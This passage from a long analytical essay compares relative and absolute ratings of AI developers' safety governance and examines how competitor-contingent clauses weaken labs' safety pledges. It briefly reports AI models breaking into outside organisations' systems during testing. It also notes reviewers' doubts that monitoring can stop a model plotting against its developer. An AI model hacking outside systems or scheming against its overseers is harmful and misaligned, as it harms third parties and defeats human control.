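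Reviewers may have become stricter about Risk Assessment. This domain had the same six indicators in both editions, but six of the eight companies that appear in both got lower grades in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+, although the institute praised OpenAI for a broader set of tests and more varied external testing. Reviewers may have expected more from companies whose models had become more dangerous. If so, the rising requirement was already affecting the grades. But the companies' testing may also have become worse, or the new panel may have been harsher.

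The institute has sometimes had to change the scale because it could not repeat a measurement. After July 2025, it dropped two indicators because they relied on security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the technology company Cisco that no one could rerun on newer models. It then added three indicators on voluntary commitments and, in 2026, two more on military use and on how companies respond to major safety incidents.

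### MSCI's version numbers

MSCI routinely resets its scale and records each reset in a version number. In version 4.3.4 of its ESG Ratings model, the first digit marks a major revision and the second a minor one. The last digit counts what MSCI calls interim updates to the industry minimum and maximum. MSCI made ten of these updates between March 2022 and July 2025. They covered semiconductors four times, interactive media three times and software once.

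A reset can change a company's letter by more than one grade. Suppose an industry has a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 7. A company with a weighted average of 5.5 gets an industry-adjusted score of 6.25, which is an A. If its peers improve and MSCI raises the limits to 4 and 8, the same company gets 3.75, which is a BB, two grades lower. The company is no worse than before, but its rating falls because its peers improved, which is what MSCI wants a relative rating to reflect.

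The timing of baseline updates also affects ratings. If a whole industry improves between updates, many of its companies may get upgrades that disappear at the next one. An investor who compares a company's letter ratings from just before and just after an update could see a sudden drop that reflects months of gradual improvement across the industry.

The history lists the industries that MSCI updated but not the old and new limits, so a reader can see that the limits for semiconductors changed in July 2025 but not in which direction or by how much. MSCI also reviews which issues matter in each industry and sometimes changes the industry groups. In March 2026, for example, it moved makers of laboratory tools from the health care equipment group into their own group. A company's letter rating can therefore change because MSCI altered the limits, the topics or the peers.

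### IQ tests and the AIQ Score

Publishers of IQ tests have dealt with a rising baseline for decades. During the 20th century, people in many countries got steadily better at answering IQ questions, by the equivalent of roughly three IQ points per decade, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it. The average IQ stays at 100 because publishers regularly renorm the test, which means giving it to a new sample of people and setting that sample's average to 100.

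Renorming means that the same performance earns a lower score on a newer scale, because the new comparison group did better. If the average rises three points per decade, someone who scores 100 on a scale from 20 years ago would score about 94 on a new one. A psychologist therefore has to know when the publisher last set the norms before comparing two people's scores.

AIQA Global's AIQ Score has the same problem, because the firm promises both a mean of 100 and ratings that anyone can reproduce years later. It can deliver both only if it treats each year's scale as a separate version.

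Suppose that law firms in 2026 average 50 percent of the available points, with a standard deviation of 10, and that AIQA Global uses the usual IQ scale of 15 points per standard deviation. A law firm with 50 percent scores 100. By 2028 the sector has improved to an average of 60 percent, with the same spread. If the firm regrades the law firm's 2026 systems, it has two options:

| Scale | Calculation | Score for the 2026 systems | Sector average in 2028 |
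|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 norms | 100 + 15 × (50 − 50) ÷ 10 | 100 | 115 |
| 2028 norms | 100 + 15 × (50 − 60) ÷ 10 | 85 | 100 |

While the sector is improving, no single scale can both replicate the old score and keep the mean at 100. With the 2026 norms, the old score replicates but the mean is no longer 100, and switching to the 2028 norms returns the mean to 100 but changes the score.

Shashoua quotes co-founder Chase Malackowski as saying the regrading would use "the same model". If that includes the old comparison data, the law firm would score 100 again in 2028, but that score would reflect its position among its peers in 2026. A client who saw it could easily think the firm was still average.

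Two of the firm's six principles for AI assurance, "Comparable" and "Continuously Updated", are in a similar tension. If legislators amend the EU AI Act, one of the standards behind the score, and the firm updates its 250 data points to match, the raw scores will change as well as the norms, and the old averages will not be enough to reproduce an old rating.

The mean may also move a lot in the first few years because the firm has few companies to compare. Early clients may be unusually well governed, since a company that expects a bad score has little reason to pay for one. If the firm calculates the mean from its clients, the mean would fall as companies with more typical governance join, and the early clients' scores would rise with each rescaling even if their governance didn't change.

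## When every company improves, and when every company lags

The case against relative scores is a short argument with three premises:

1. A relative score gives only a company's position among its peers.
2. That position can stay the same while the whole group's level of practice rises or falls.
3. Readers take the score as a measure of the level.

If all three are true, relative scores mislead people about how well companies govern AI.

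The first premise is true, with small exceptions. Min-max scores and z-scores preserve the gaps between companies as well as their order, and MSCI's limits on its industry minimums add a little information about absolute level. The argument doesn't apply to the AI Safety Index or SaferAI's ratings unless somebody reduces them to a ranking.

The second premise is arithmetic, and the only doubt is how often it matters. Companies' scores rarely change by the same amount. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, OpenAI gained 1 point between 2023 and 2024 while AI21 Labs gained 50. But the premise requires only part of the change to be shared across the group, and AI developers have many reasons to change in similar ways. They face the same new laws, copy one another's techniques and feel the same pressure to release models quickly.

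### How people read relative ratings

The third premise is the weakest, because there is little research on how people interpret AI governance ratings. Research on fund ratings is a reasonable substitute, since investors have used relative fund ratings for decades.

In March 2016 the research firm Morningstar began rating the sustainability of mutual funds from one to five globes, relative to other funds in the same category. The top tenth of each category got five globes and the bottom tenth got one, so a fund could earn five even if every fund in its category held heavy polluters. In a 2019 study, Samuel Hartzmark and Abigail Sussman found that in the eleven months after the ratings began, investors withdrew more than $12 billion from one-globe funds and put more than $24 billion into five-globe funds. Investors largely ignored the more detailed sustainability scores that Morningstar published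 alongside the globes. In an experiment, people also expected funds with more globes to earn higher returns, although the researchers found no evidence that they did.

Investors acted on a simplified relative grade even though information about the absolute level was available. The study doesn't show that they misunderstood the grade, because someone who has already chosen a category of fund may only want to know which fund in it is best.

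Morningstar's older star ratings, which reward past returns, offer a better test. Until June 2002 Morningstar ranked all US stock funds together, so when one investment style did well, many funds of that style had four or five stars. It then began to rank funds only against others of the same style. Itzhak Ben-David and colleagues found in research published in 2022 that investors had been chasing stars, and so had put money into whichever style was doing well. That pattern quickly faded once Morningstar spread the stars evenly across styles. Investors seem to have followed the number of stars without thinking much about which funds Morningstar was comparing.

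Readers of AI ratings may do better when the absolute level is shown. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* called the Index a "safety ranking" in which Anthropic had "eclipsed its competitors", but it also gave the C+ and noted that no company got an A in any category. Readers who see only "first", "top decile" or "AA" don't learn the level, and the fund evidence suggests that many won't look further. The third premise is therefore plausible for a relative score shown alone and doubtful for one shown next to an absolute grade.

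### A rising level and a rising requirement

Suppose adequate practice requires 70 points. All five companies from the earlier examples fall short, since the best has 60. Each company then gains 15 points, perhaps because a new law makes them all test their models more thoroughly.

Company A now has 75 points and is adequate, but none of its relative scores has changed. Someone who followed only those scores would not learn that a buyer can now find an adequate supplier, which is the most important news about the industry.

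Now suppose that the companies release more dangerous models, and the requirement rises from 70 to 90.

| Company | Old score | Old shortfall (requirement 70) | New score | Shortfall if the requirement is still 70 | Shortfall if the requirement is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 75 | None | 15 |
| B | 45 | 25 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 55 | 15 | 35 |
| D | 30 | 40 | 45 | 25 | 45 |
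| E | 25 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 50 |

A is 15 points short instead of 10, even though its improvement was real. The same happens to every company, because:

change in shortfall = rise in the requirement − rise in the company's score

Here that is 20 − 15 = 5 points. A relative score includes neither the 20 nor the 15. An absolute score includes the 15, so it would correctly show that A had improved by 15 points, but a reader could easily conclude that A had become safer when its margin had got worse. The argument against relative scores therefore only partly supports absolute ones, which can also mislead when they are given without a requirement.

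If each company instead lost 15 points, their ranks, percentiles, min-max scores and z-scores would again stay the same. Something similar could happen to real ratings if rivals relaxed a safeguard at the same time, as four leading developers did with their pledges to pause.

### When a rare disclosure becomes common

ISS's questions on AI show how a practice can stop earning credit as it spreads. ISS calls a formal AI policy a "primary differentiator" of governance leaders in 2026, when about 9 percent of the US companies it analysed disclose one. It also says AI policies and oversight "may rapidly expand" through the market, as practices on climate and information security did.

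ISS has published only one snapshot, from January 2026, so nobody can yet measure the spread. But the effect on a relative score is easy to work out for a hypothetical rater that scores companies on this question alone, using the percentile formula that counts half of the tied companies as beaten.

| Share of companies with a policy | Percentile with a policy | Percentile without | z-score with a policy | z-score without | Chance that two random companies differ |
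|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 95.5 | 45.5 | 3.2 | −0.3 | 16% |
| 50% | 75 | 25 | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| 90% | 55 | 5 | 0.3 | −3 | 18% |
| 100% | 50 | – | Undefined | – | 0% |

A company that publishes a policy early and never changes it can fall from the 95th percentile to the 50th solely because its peers improve.

In the last column, a disclosure's power to distinguish companies rises as the share with a policy grows from 9 percent to half, because more companies have a policy while many still lack one. Past half, that power falls. The kind of company the question singles out also changes. At 9 percent, it identifies a few leaders but is nearly useless for finding laggards, since almost every company lacks a policy. By 90 percent, it identifies a few laggards, and having a policy earns a company almost no credit.

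A rater who wants to rank companies would have good reason to drop a question once nearly all of them pass it. But the question would still be useful to readers who want to know how good the companies' practices are, because a practice that everyone follows may be one of the most valuable. If the question were dropped and companies later abandoned the practice, their ratings would not fall.

Because the figure is only 9 percent, a company can rank as a leader, in the top tenth of the US market on ISS's policy question, by having any AI policy at all. That policy could be one that would look poor if the other companies had policies too. ISS says the broader market remains "structurally unequipped" to oversee AI.

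### What a C+ at the top means

A company can rank first among its peers even when the whole industry lags. Anthropic came first overall in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 results, with a C+, and first in five of the six domains.

The institute's low grades are most striking for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The highest grade in this category is a D+ on the scorecard, although the institute's text gives it as a C−. Reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". They doubted two of the main lines of research, studying a model's internal workings (interpretability) and monitoring its written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". A developer may discover that a model is plotting against it and still have no reliable way to stop the model.

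Anthropic's C+ partly hides this weakness because the institute averages the six domain grades. If existential safety were excluded, Anthropic's average would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, a B−. A B+ for sharing information offsets a D+ for planning how to keep control of very capable AI. If a company cannot be safe overall without existential safety, its lowest domain grade is a better measure of adequacy than its average.

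The grades also have no pass mark. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers plainly did not think that any company had passed. In December 2025 the institute wrote that "even the strongest performers" lacked the concrete safeguards and independent oversight that such powerful systems demand. That judges the companies against a requirement, and it is much harsher than a C+ sounds. A reader could still assume that the six companies without an F passed, because a C+ is a passing grade in American schools and the institute describes only its three Fs as "failing".

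Events after the July edition support the harsher reading. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in which AI models broke into the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic followed on July 30, after its staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on August 5, and Google disclosed three on September 18, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. These four companies rank highest in the Index, so the incidents show that a high rank did not guarantee that a company could contain its models during testing. The ranking could still be right, since lower-ranked companies may have had incidents that they failed to notice or chose not to report.

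The grades may not measure the level accurately. Axios points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A panel with different views would probably have graded more generously, at least on existential safety. The highest score SaferAI gave was 34 percent, which suggests that the low marks don't depend entirely on this panel, although SaferAI's staff also work on AI risk and the two ratings share indicators.

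Mistral, which came last, disputes the standard. It told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight developers, who let customers download and run their models, because those customers decide how to fine-tune a model and which safety controls to add. Mistral has a point about some indicators, such as monitoring how people use a model, which is much harder for a developer that gives its model away. But customer control could also justify a stricter standard, because a developer can't withdraw a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Mistral's rank among nine companies can't settle what an adequate open-weight developer would do.

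### "Safest" and "safe" come apart

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interests, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signatories at the launch. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, put the number above 1,000.

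The signatories include Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute, whose Index ranks Anthropic first. David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers for the July edition, also signed. First place does not certify that a company is safe, so Tegmark can consistently believe that Anthropic has better safety practices than its eight competitors and that investors should think twice before buying its shares. In the statement, the signatories judge Anthropic against what they think safety requires, not against its rivals.

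The statement singles out Anthropic largely because of its branding, not its rank. Its introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, but says that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) likewise criticizes the gap between the company's branding and its conduct. In effect, the signatories allege that people have made the mistake in the third premise and that Anthropic has profited from it.

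Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the Center accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, dropping its unilateral pause commitment in February, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* adds that the bills were in California and New York, and that Anthropic's securities filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Mint's account of the filing mentions no safety rank. Listed companies often quote their MSCI letter rating in annual and sustainability reports, but there is little evidence so far that AI developers use a particular governance rating to sell shares, and a general reputation for caution may work just as well.

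Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. The closest thing to a reply is an earlier statement, made after a departing researcher accused the company in September 2026 of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson's answer that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company was partly answering an absolute claim with a relative one, which could be true even if the researcher was right. Anthropic also gave evidence about its absolute level of safety, citing its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards, which the Center accuses it of weakening.

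Later in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a system behave as people intend) and to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The delay is closer to what the critics were asking for than a comparison with rivals, though KTVU does not present it as an answer to the statement.

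The statement has its own weakness in that it never defines "safe", whereas the Index at least publishes its indicators. The signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign to pause AI. They can hardly share a standard that Anthropic would have to meet. Some signatories also have ties to Anthropic's competitors, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI. Readers can check the charges one by one because they concern specific conduct, but the charges don't show how much Anthropic would have to change to count as safe.

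In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment", and that opinions of Anthropic depend largely on what people think would be sufficient. Anthropic's faults look fixable if the problems of AI safety mainly call for care and competence, but things look grim for every developer if they require much more than that. People on both sides could accept the same score for Anthropic and still disagree about whether it was high enough.

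### The T.J. Hooper and the law on industry custom

A company that answers criticism by pointing to its peers is using a common defence in American negligence cases, which is that the defendant did what everyone else in the trade does. The best-known ruling against that defence is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1932.

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing a coal barge from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank both barges. Other tugs on the route had heard radio forecasts of bad weather and taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working receiver.

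The trial judge held the tugs liable, partly because he thought tug operators customarily carried radios. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, disagreed about the custom. He found that only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the rest left the matter to their crews. He still held the tugs liable, because a good receiver cost little, worked reliably and would have warned the masters in time. Hand reasoned that common practice is often prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts have to decide for themselves what care requires.

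Judged against their industry, the tugs were ordinary. Hand instead compared the cost of radios with the danger they would have averted, and he did not accept other companies' failure to supply them as an excuse. He still used the industry as evidence, because the one company that supplied radios had shown that doing so was practical.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had already written in 1903 that common practice may be evidence of what ought to be done but does not fix the standard. In most American courts today, a company can offer its compliance with industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, and a victim can offer a departure from custom as evidence of carelessness, but neither settles the case. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), for example, a tenant was badly cut when an ordinary glass shower door broke. New York's highest court let him rely on evidence that landlords commonly installed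 shatterproof glass, but said the jury still had to decide whether the custom was reasonable.

Medicine is the main exception. Courts have traditionally judged doctors by what their profession customarily does, because juries know little about medicine. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State refused to defer to custom. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, since few of them have it, and a young woman had lost much of her sight to the disease. The court quoted Hand and held that the doctors should have given her the test, which was inexpensive and harmless. The state legislature passed a law in response the next year that was meant to restore the professional standard.

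The legal scholar Richard Epstein criticised Hand's rule in a 1992 article. He argued that custom deserves much more weight when the parties deal with each other by contract, because tug owners and their customers know the costs and risks far better than a judge. His argument is fairly strong for shipping, where a customer that wanted radios could have paid for them. It is much weaker for AI, because many of the people a dangerous model could harm have no contract with its developer and no say in its safeguards.

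People are already suing AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's July report describes a growing number of wrongful-death cases in which families allege that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves, and Hiscott and Hendrycks report new lawsuits over loss of control of AI systems. Under Hand's rule, a developer could not defeat a negligence claim merely by showing that it ranked first or that no rival took the missing precaution, though its rank might still help it with a jury. An indicator-by-indicator rating could help either side, since it documents which precautions at least one competitor has adopted.

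However, Hand's reasoning works best for cheap precautions that people already know how to take, like carrying a radio. AI developers have some of these, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy or letting outsiders test a model. For existential safety, reviewers don't think anyone has an adequate method, and a court can't easily fault one developer for lacking a method that doesn't exist. Under negligence law, a court can still ask whether the developer should have gone ahead at all, but courts are reluctant to answer that question for a whole industry.

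### When position is what a reader needs

Relative scores have three good defences, and each works under particular conditions.

One is that they remove shocks common to every company. In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström showed that an employer gains from comparing workers only because the comparison filters out luck that they share. If all the salespeople in a region sell less during a recession, the one who sells 5 percent less may be the best of them. The same goes for AI ratings. Suppose that a company's score changes between two editions for three reasons:

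change in score = change in the rater's strictness + change common to the industry + the company's own change

Subtracting the average change from each company's change shows only how that company changed relative to the others. If a new panel of reviewers deducts 10 points from everyone, the relative scores correctly stay the same, while the absolute scores wrongly suggest a decline. But if every company cuts its safety testing and loses 10 points, the relative scores also stay the same, which hides a real decline. The subtraction can't separate stricter reviewers from an industry-wide decline, because both have the same effect on every score.

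Holmström's result assumes that the shared luck is outside the workers' control. A recession or a stricter panel meets that condition. An industry-wide retreat from safety does not, because the companies caused it. Relative scores are therefore useful for judging which managers did well in a difficult year, but they are a poor measure of how the industry as a whole performed.

The second defence is that comparison shows what is feasible. The radios on one company's tugs did this, and SaferAI's peer ceiling does it in numbers. This helps a regulator judge how much it can demand without asking for the impossible. But where every company is weak, as in existential safety, comparison gives a regulator almost nothing to copy, and what is needed may go far beyond anything a company has done.

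The third defence applies to buyers who must choose one supplier. If a hospital has to buy an AI system from one of the five companies and cares only about governance, it should choose A whether A has 60 points or 75, and whether the requirement is 70 or 90.

A ranks first throughout, but a hospital that can decline to buy should refuse all five companies while A has 60 points and the requirement is 70, buy from A once it has 75, and refuse again if the requirement rises to 90. A hospital weighing governance against price also needs more than the ranking, because B might be much cheaper, and whether A is worth the extra money depends on how much better it is. Many choices are less forced than they seem, because a buyer can wait, restrict what the system does or add its own safeguards.

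*Anthropic*, The Week's round-up of press commentary, describes a similar argument for the company's existence. It cites Jasmine Sun of the New York Times, who writes that Amodei believes powerful AI might destroy humanity and that survival depends on his company building superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors do. If somebody is certain to build superintelligence, the world is like the hospital that must buy, and it makes sense to prefer the developer with the best practices, even if they are inadequate. If governments and companies could slow down or stop, the world is more like the hospital that can decline, and whether Anthropic is good enough matters more than whether it is the best.

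Amodei does not rely entirely on the first view. In the essay that announced the delay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also asked for an industry slowdown. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a commitment that depends on an absolute judgement about safety.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signatory of the November statement, questions how forced the choice is. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can build it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who does build it has an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances". For Anthropic, that would mean using its leading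 position to help create an option in which nobody has to settle for the best of an inadequate group.

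## How comparison with rivals changes what companies do

Soares wants the leading company to change the circumstances for everyone, and a published comparison might do a little of that by making laggards want to catch up. Economists' models of this pressure, which date from the early 1980s, explain why comparing companies can make all of them work harder, and why it sometimes fails or pushes them in the wrong direction.

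### How a yardstick draws out effort

In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer worked out how a regulator could use comparison to control local monopolies, such as hospitals that a public insurer pays. If the insurer refunds each hospital's own costs, no hospital gains by cutting them. Under Shleifer's method, which he called yardstick competition, the insurer instead pays each hospital according to the costs of the others.

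Suppose that three identical hospitals each treat 1,000 patients a year at $1,000 per patient, and that each could cut this to $900 by spending $50,000 on better equipment. The regulator pays each hospital the average cost per patient of the other two, plus the average amount that those two spent on equipment. A hospital's profit then depends on what all three do:

| | This hospital does not cut costs | This hospital cuts costs |
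|---|---|---|
| The other two do not | $0 | $50,000 |
| The other two do | −$50,000 | $0 |

Each of the three hospitals is $50,000 better off if it cuts costs, whatever the others do, so all three cut them. They end up level, with no extra profit, but the insurer now pays less for care. A company's position in a relative rating can likewise stay the same because the comparison made every company improve, which complicates the case against relative scores.

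The result depends on strong assumptions. The hospitals must be alike and act independently, and the regulator must measure costs accurately and stick to the rule even when a hospital loses money. AI governance ratings are a much weaker yardstick. Raters don't pay companies, so the reward for a good score is a better reputation with customers, recruits and officials. Raters also mostly see documents, so a company may find it easier to raise its score by improving its documents than by improving its practices.

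Holmström also showed that if workers share no luck, comparing them only adds their colleagues' luck to each worker's result, which makes pay riskier without making anyone work harder.

### Where the pressure fails

Comparison motivates companies poorly when their scores are far apart. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Mistral was more than two points behind Anthropic. If only first place earned praise, Mistral would have almost no chance of earning it, and Anthropic could lose 0.37 points and still be first. Shleifer suggested that regulators adjust for differences they can observe, such as how sick a hospital's patients are. A rater with nine companies has too few to estimate such adjustments.

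Companies can also hold back together. In research published in 2005, Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul found workers doing this on a British fruit farm. The farm had paid pickers according to how their output compared with their colleagues' average, so anyone who picked faster lowered everyone else's pay. When the managers switched to a fixed rate per kilogram, the average worker's productivity rose by at least 50 percent. Under the old scheme, the pickers had worked more slowly to protect one another's pay, especially their friends', but only where they could see how fast the others worked.

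AI developers can easily watch one another because they publish their safety policies. A developer that reads a rival's weaker policy may see no need to exceed it, and the rival may reason the same way, even if neither proposes a deal. There is no evidence that developers have agreed to do little on safety, and they are not friends. But they have a motive the pickers lacked, because a developer that spends less on safeguards can release models sooner.

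### Fixed grades and grades on a curve

Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos asked in a 2010 paper how a teacher should grade students who care only about their standing in the class. They proved that fixed grade boundaries motivate students better than a curve if each student's luck is independent of the others'. They also found that broad letter grades often work better than exact marks.

Suppose company A scores 60 without effort and 75 with it, company B scores 45 without effort and 55 with it, and company C scores 40. If a rater publishes exact scores, the order is always A, B, C. If the rater instead grades on a curve that gives the top grade to one company in three, A always gets it. In both cases, companies that care only about their standing have no reason to make an effort.

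Suppose the rater publishes only letter grades, with an A for 70 points or more and a B for 50 or more. Company A has to work to stay ahead of Company B, because at 60 points it could get the same grade as Company B. Company B has to work to stay ahead of Company C.

The Future of Life Institute's fixed letter grades resemble this scheme, though the institute also publishes each company's exact score, which probably weakens the effect. The condition about luck matters too, because if a new panel is harsher on everybody, the companies share that bad luck and a fixed scale marks them all down for it. Real companies also care about more than their standing, and a developer that expects lawsuits or new laws has reasons to improve whatever its grade.

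### What companies did after outsiders rated them

The best evidence on how companies respond to ratings comes from environmental ratings. In a 2010 paper, Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred US companies, some of them rated by KLD, a research firm serving socially responsible investors, and some not. KLD had widened its coverage, so many companies received their first rating for reasons unrelated to their recent conduct. Companies that received poor ratings later improved their environmental performance, measured by toxic emissions, more than the other companies did. The improvement came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and companies that could still make low-cost improvements.

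In a 2015 study, Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley examined how environmental ratings of a company's peers affected the company's own toxic emissions. Rated companies cut emissions further when more of their peers were also rated. Some unrated companies cut theirs too, depending on how much competition and regulation they faced. If AI ratings work similarly, a developer that no one rates might still improve because its rivals are rated.

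Both studies rely on emissions that companies report themselves to the US government, and heavy polluters have more room to improve with or without a rating. Sharkey and Bromley's study also lacked random assignment, so industries with many rated companies may have differed in other ways. But both studies measure an outcome separate from the rating. By contrast, an AI developer can raise its governance score by writing a better policy, and no public figure comparable to tons of chemicals shows whether its models became safer.

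### Why a rise after a rating proves little

Restaurant hygiene grades show how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the grades in 1998. In 2003 Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that this had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent, and their study became a standard example of the power of disclosure. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found that the effect did not hold up. California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state before the grades began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

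There is much less evidence about AI developers. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the clearest example. Its researchers' requests led directly to new disclosures in 2024, though far fewer companies cooperated the next year.

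The institute's own evidence that the AI Safety Index influences companies is that they take part in its survey. Five of the nine companies completed the 2026 survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Max Tegmark told Axios that there had been little or no interest at first and that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He chairs the institute, so he has reason to hope this is true. Answering the survey also earns credit in the Index, so a company may respond to raise its grade and change nothing else.

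Meta's higher score in the latest edition has several possible explanations. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on April 8, announced a more rigorous safety framework and a safety report for its Muse Spark model. Meta could have been reacting to its poor grade in December, preparing for the risks of Muse Spark, or preparing for the EU and US legal deadlines that the Future of Life Institute mentions when it describes companies' fuller frameworks. The grade may also have risen partly because Meta answered the survey this time.

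A better test needs a comparison group, but almost every large developer already has a rating. Raters could instead experiment within companies. A rater such as SaferAI could send each company a random half of its suggested improvements, publish the rest a year later, and check whether companies improved more on the half they had seen. Some useful advice would arrive late, and a company might ignore the suggestions it received because it had other plans. Still, the experiment would be better evidence of a rating's effect than another rise in the average.

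### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Developers also compare themselves with rivals in their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that nine of twelve published policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Some developers have since weakened these pledges by adding competitor-contingent clauses, which let a company relax a safeguard depending on what its rivals do.

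OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has the most explicit clause on responding to rivals. It allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

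A less prominent passage in the same document may matter as much. When OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same danger thresholds. They do this in the ordinary review, but the duty to announce a change applies only under a separate clause. The advisers could therefore conceivably accept weaker safeguards because a rival's are weak, without having to tell the public.

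OpenAI may soon replace these terms. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had begun the rewrite after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has fewer conditions. When staff decide whether a model that could help someone do harm is safe enough to release, they may consider the capabilities and protections of other public models. If similar models have few protections, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also secure model weights below its own recommended level if it judges the lower level adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google must still conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not promise to announce such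 decisions or to stay ahead of the weakest rival.

Anthropic's clauses instead add duties when rivals behave well. Until February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It had always reserved the right to revise that promise if other developers did not make similar ones. The third version of the policy dropped the promise. Semafor, citing TIME, reported one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

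The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the old policy aimed to reduce absolute risk to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new one separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

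| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
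| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress. Neither of the first two promises applies if two rivals reach that level and one of them has weak protections, because Anthropic is then not alone in the lead and not all of its leading competitors are careful. One careless leading developer can therefore release Anthropic from its duty to match the careful ones.

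Two features of Anthropic's policy limit this. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, though outsiders can hardly check this statement of intent. And if Anthropic justifies a risky decision largely by pointing to rivals' models, the risk report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest in its governance. Anthropic must also publish an analysis of how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and how far the comparison affected its decision. These duties are stricter than Google's, and the published analysis would give outsiders specific claims to dispute.

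Meta's first framework included comparison with rivals in its definition of danger. METR quotes a threshold that depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A second model that gave the same help would not uniquely enable it, so the first company to release a dangerous model would make later ones look acceptable. In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control.

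### How one weak safeguard lowers the others

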